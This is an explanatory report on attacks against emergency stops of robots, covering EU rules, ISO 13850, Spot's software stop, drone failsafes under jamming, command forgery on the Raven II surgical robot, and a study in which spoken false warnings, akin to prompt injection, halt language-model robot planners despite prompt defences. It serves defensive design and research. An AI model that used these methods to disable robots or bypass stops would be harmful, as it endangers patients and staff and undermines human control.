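### When the EU rules apply

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, confirms the starting date of 20 January 2027. Some older documents give 14 January because the EU corrected the dates in the original text, as a table from IBF Solutions shows.

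Industry groups tried to delay the cybersecurity requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the requirements were unclear, that the relevant standards would arrive too late and that manufacturers might have to redesign their products twice. The groups wanted the requirements to take effect at the same time as the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which apply from December 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement.

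According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, the Commission did not foresee a delay to the Machinery Regulation's starting date of January 2027. A change to EU law in July affected other duties but not this date, which the Austrian newspaper Heute repeated in November 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the Commission must move the requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the regulation by 2 August 2028. These requirements could affect, for example, a vision system that detects people.

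Manufacturers will have little time to use EN 50742, the standard on protection against tampering that is meant to help them comply. The Commission's minutes gave October 2026 as the target for publication. On 5 October, IBF Solutions described the standard as a final draft awaiting a vote. Under the draft, manufacturers identify the software, data and connections that safety depends on, assess how someone might tamper with them, and assign each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, and level 3 is for functions that are very likely to be attacked.

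The protections in the draft closely match the lessons of TRITON. They include authentication for changes to settings such as motor speed limits, signed software that the machine checks when it starts, and a safe state that the machine enters if it detects tampering with its safety data. Manufacturers can instead follow IEC 62443, an existing series of standards for industrial security. For some higher-risk categories of machine, a manufacturer may certify its own product only if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards. Otherwise, an independent body must assess it.

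The new rules cover machines that reach the market from 20 January 2027. Heute notes that they don't affect robot mowers already in use, and that shops may keep selling models that were on the market before then. The same would apply to a hospital's existing delivery robots, so a robot bought in 2026 could work for another decade with a speed limit that anyone with the maintenance password can edit.

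## Stop commands and attacks that halt the robot

The hospital robot's emergency stop ranks above even its speed limit, because the red button has to work when everything else has failed. Anyone in the corridor can press it, since the first person to notice a child's foot near a wheel may be a visitor. A malicious visitor can therefore keep the medicine from reaching Station 101 until somebody restarts the robot, although pressing the button won't send P1 to Station 103.

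### What the emergency-stop standard requires

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, covers emergency stops on almost every kind of machine. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as freeing a trapped person. The standard also requires a design in which nobody has to consider the effects before pressing the button, so the designers must consider them in advance.

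A badge reader or password prompt on the stop button would conflict with these rules. The European Commission describes the usual device, a red button on a yellow background, as clearly visible and quickly accessible. A shroud around the button can prevent accidental presses but not deliberate ones.

A category 0 stop cuts the machine's motor power immediately, while a category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. Designers use a risk assessment to choose between them.

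The stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine, which takes a separate decision. Under the standard, the stop button is an addition to other safeguards, so the hospital can't remove the speed limit just because the robot has one.

ISO last confirmed the standard in December 2020 and opened another review in October 2025. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still showed the 2015 edition under review and listed no project to replace it.

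### Spot's software stop

A red button only helps people who can reach it, but Spot also has a software stop that works from a distance. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* calls each program that can trigger this stop an endpoint. An endpoint might run on the operator's tablet.

The operator's software sends Spot a configuration that sets the number of endpoints and the maximum time each may go between check-ins. Each endpoint then registers and keeps checking in. Each check-in either allows motor power, commands the robot to sit down before cutting power, or commands it to cut power immediately. The motors can run only while every endpoint checks in on time and allows motor power. The program that last obtained the lease controls Spot's movement, but any endpoint can stop the robot.

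According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, an abrupt loss of motor power makes Spot drop, so programmers should have it sit first where possible.

With each check-in, the endpoint also answers a challenge by returning a number the robot sent with every binary digit flipped. A correct answer shows that the endpoint is running and receiving messages, but anyone can flip digits, so Spot relies on its login to verify who is answering.

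An attacker who blocks the Wi-Fi can halt Spot without a login, because the robot stops when it loses contact for too long. Longer timeouts make this harder but also let the robot run for longer after a real failure. One type of endpoint can have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, which is too long to offer much protection. Adding endpoints also adds links whose failure can stop the robot. DroneDeploy describes one arrangement that needs only the tablet and another that needs two programs. If each of two links failed independently on 1% of deliveries, about 2% of deliveries would end in a stop.

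Someone who can log in and change the configuration can stop the robot by setting a new one, which clears the registered endpoints and makes the robot behave as if one of them had cut the power. Since version 3.3, Spot accepts a configuration with no endpoints, so the same person could remove the software stop altogether. Spot can also have hardware stops, and any active stop keeps the motors off. The hospital would want at least one stop that doesn't depend on this configuration.

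### When a drone loses its link

A drone 50 metres up can't safely switch off its motors the way Spot can sit down. ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk, and cutting a drone's motors in flight often wouldn't reduce it. A drone therefore needs a different response to losing contact with its controller, and its owner has to choose one before take-off.

By drowning out the radio, a jammer can trigger whichever failsafe response the owner of a PX4 drone has stored, without forging a message or breaking a key:

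| Stored response | What a jammer could gain |
|---|---|
| Hold position | The drone stays where it is and drains its battery |
| Return home | The drone abandons its mission and flies to a place the jammer may know |
| Land | The drone comes down near the place where the jamming began |
| Stop the motors | The drone falls |
| None | The drone carries on with its stored mission, but the pilot can't recall it |

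An attacker who jams a drone's signal can choose when the drone responds, but not how. Also falsifying the drone's satellite position gives the attacker more influence, because "return home" may then send the drone somewhere else.

The hospital robot faces a milder version of this choice. If it loses Wi-Fi on the way to Station 101, it could keep going, since the pharmacist's signed mission is valid until 14:30, but then she couldn't recall P1 if she noticed a wrong label. Letting the robot continue for, say, two minutes before it pulls over would limit both the delay a jammer can cause and the time she can't control it.

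### The Raven II experiments

The Raven II is a research robot with two surgical arms, which a surgeon moves from a console over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) put an attacking computer on that network. Their 20 participants, all engineering and computer-science students, used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard in a simplified version of a surgical training exercise.

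Delays alone made the robot much harder to use. Bonaci and colleagues published times for three participants, which average as follows:

| Delay added to the messages | Average time to move the blocks |
|---|---|
| None | 46 seconds |
| About 100 milliseconds | 112 seconds |
| 300 to 700 milliseconds, varying | 535 seconds |

Individual results varied widely. With the longest delays, one person took 229 seconds and another took 745.

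The participants coped better with altered commands. Of the five who rated this attack, four seemed to notice it, and all five finished the task. They adjusted within about 1.5 seconds, even when the attacker completely reversed the two arms. Random combinations of changes were more disruptive, causing people to drop blocks or trigger the emergency stop.

The attackers could also take control from the surgeon. The Raven II accepted commands from any source and gave priority to the one with the highest sequence number, a running count meant to reveal lost messages. A forged command with a higher number made the robot ignore the surgeon's.

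The attackers could misuse the stop because the robot's software halted the whole system whenever a command would move an arm too fast or outside its permitted area. One forged command of this kind could halt the robot, and repeating it prevented anyone from resetting the robot properly. The speed and area limits worked as designed, but the robot didn't check who had sent the command that broke them. Trimming the command to fit the limits, as the wall filter does, would avoid the halt, but the arm would still obey the attacker within those limits.

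Bonaci and colleagues recommended authenticating every message as a minimum. They tested encryption on a computer placed between the console and the robot. Encryption used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and didn't noticeably raise processor load. They didn't measure how it affected a surgeon's work, and it wouldn't stop an attacker on the network from delaying or dropping messages.

*Raven* (2019), a review of research that used these robots, cites three papers on the cybersecurity of remote surgery. Their results are useful as history, but they come from a research machine and don't show that today's hospital systems have the same flaws.

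### False warnings to language-model planners

A robot with a language-model planner may also halt if a loudspeaker in the corridor plays a believable safety warning. This attack resembles prompt injection, but a planner trained to ignore all instructions from its surroundings would also ignore a nurse who shouts a real warning.

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this on four models acting as a simulated household robot. Each model received a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech, and chose one of 25 actions. They tested 15 short phrases by adding them to the transcript, some ordering the robot to stop and others reporting a hazard. They repeated each single-phrase test 20 times.

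When the instructions treated speech as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped InternVL3.5-38B in 45.0% of trials, GPT-5-Nano in 70.4%, Gemini-3-Flash in 71.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 84.0%.

Steinberg and Gal then tried six defences, all of them written into the model's instructions. The right-hand column includes trials in which the robot raised a false alarm or kept acknowledging the warning instead of working. The figures are averages over the four models:

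| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and alert the operator | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore all warnings in speech | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

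The registered-voice rule did little because the model receives only text and can't recognise a voice from it. An attacker with a loudspeaker can get around even the rule that looks best, waiting for three warnings, by playing three. In a separate test, three different warnings stopped the models in 79.2% to 98.3% of trials, compared with 29.2% to 80.0% for one warning repeated three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence, although one loudspeaker could have played them all.

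Qwen accounts for much of the remaining disruption. When told to ignore spoken warnings, it stopped in only 10.0% of trials but was disrupted in some way in 98.0%, usually because it kept acknowledging the warning. It was often disrupted this way without an attack too, so the false warnings raised its disruption rate by only 31.5 percentage points.

When instructed to ignore warnings in speech, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. Steinberg and Gal report that every defence that reduced false stops also weakened the response to real hazards.

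Removing safety training didn't solve the problem either. Across a wider set of phrases and instructions, a version of Qwen without it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. It also stalled so often without any warning that it would have performed poorly as a robot.

Some results suggest better defences. Reports of hazards that the camera could check rarely stopped the robot, while a report of a fault inside the machine stopped it more often. A planner with access to the robot's temperature readings could check that kind of claim. The models also stopped less often when the operator's orders came as text and only the surrounding speech came as audio. However, the paper describes this arrangement inconsistently, so it's unclear how much the separation itself helped.

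These tests measured a model's choices, not the movements of a real robot, and Steinberg and Gal didn't test defences outside the prompt. An attacker would also have to get the words into the transcript. A loudspeaker affects the robots within range, while a compromised speech-recognition service could halt a whole fleet.

### When to obey an unverified stop

A robot that can't tell whether a stop is genuine has to risk one of two errors. Let p be the chance that the stop is genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine stop, and D the harm from obeying a false one. Ignoring the stop costs p × H on average, and obeying it costs (1 − p) × D. The robot should therefore obey when

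p × H > (1 − p) × D,

which is the same as p > D / (H + D).

The values below are illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm, with H set at 10,000 throughout:

| Response to the stop | D | Obey if p is above | False stops per genuine one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot stands still | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| A drone holds its position | 50 | 0.5% | 200 |
| A surgical robot freezes at a critical moment, or a drone cuts its motors | 5,000 | 33% | 2 |

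The delivery robot should obey stop commands until false ones outnumber genuine ones by 1,000 to 1, because a late package does much less harm than a crushed foot. The surgical robot needs much better evidence before it stops. The drone appears twice because its threshold depends on how it stops. If it can hold its position, it can reasonably respond to a doubtful warning.

The same numbers apply to the instruction to ignore spoken warnings. Suppose the delivery robot hears 100 warnings, one of them genuine. If it obeys them all, the expected harm is 99 × 10 = 990, from the needless stops. With the instruction, the robot responds to at most 7% of genuine warnings and stops for about 11.7% of false ones. The expected harm is then at least 0.93 × 10,000 + 0.117 × 99 × 10, or about 9,400. The instruction makes the robot more available but increases the expected harm nearly tenfold.

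When D is 5,000, the loss is 495,000 if the robot obeys every warning, about 67,000 if it follows the instruction, and 10,000 if it ignores every warning. A robot with a D this high shouldn't take stop commands from unidentified voices at all, as long as the people around it have another way to stop it.

The values of H and D are hard to estimate, and they change during a job. A false stop does more harm if P1 is urgent or the robot is blocking a fire exit. Harm from repeated stops also adds up, so an attacker who halts every delivery for a week does more than a few units of harm, even if each halt does little.

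Designers should set the threshold in advance instead of letting the robot learn p from experience. Otherwise, an attacker could send false stops until the robot began ignoring real ones, much as forged answers could remove the reason to defer to an off switch. The rule also shouldn't apply to the red button, which has to work every time.

### Stopping and restarting safely

A hardwired local stop gives outsiders the least to exploit. If the button cuts motor power or applies the brakes through its own wiring, nobody can block it or trigger it over the network. An attacker has to stand next to the robot, can halt only one robot at a time, and may appear on the corridor's cameras. The hospital can accept that risk because a stopped delivery robot does so little harm.

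Remote stops can reach every robot in the building, so they need authentication and protection against replay. A visitor without a key can still use the red stop button. But authentication can block a legitimate remote stop in an emergency, for example if a nurse's certificate has expired. For a slow delivery robot, the hospital might reasonably accept unauthenticated stops from nearby devices and require authentication only for stops that affect the whole fleet.

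Restarting a robot needs stricter checks than stopping it, because a forged restart could injure someone trapped underneath. On Spot, allowing motor power doesn't turn the motors on, so a program has to send a separate command to do that. Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* describes a screen with a red button that cuts power and a green one that releases the stop. The university tutorial's script shows how easily a programmer can automate clearing the emergency stop and then taking the lease by force. A hospital could require a named member of staff to look at the robot before signing the restart, and have the robot ignore commands it received before the stop. These checks would make each malicious halt last longer, so enough staff would need permission to restart the robot, including at night.

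The robot also needs a safe state that suits its design. A delivery robot can brake and stand still, but if it is blocking a fire exit, it should first move out of the way if it can do so without endangering anyone. Spot should sit, and a drone may need to hold its position or land. On the Raven II, three joints of each arm have brakes that engage when the power fails and keep the tool from moving. A surgeon would still need a way to remove the tool from the patient.

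A good safe state reduces D, and so does a backup for the robot's job. If a nurse can unlock the compartment and carry P1 the rest of the way, a false stop means a few minutes' walk for the nurse.
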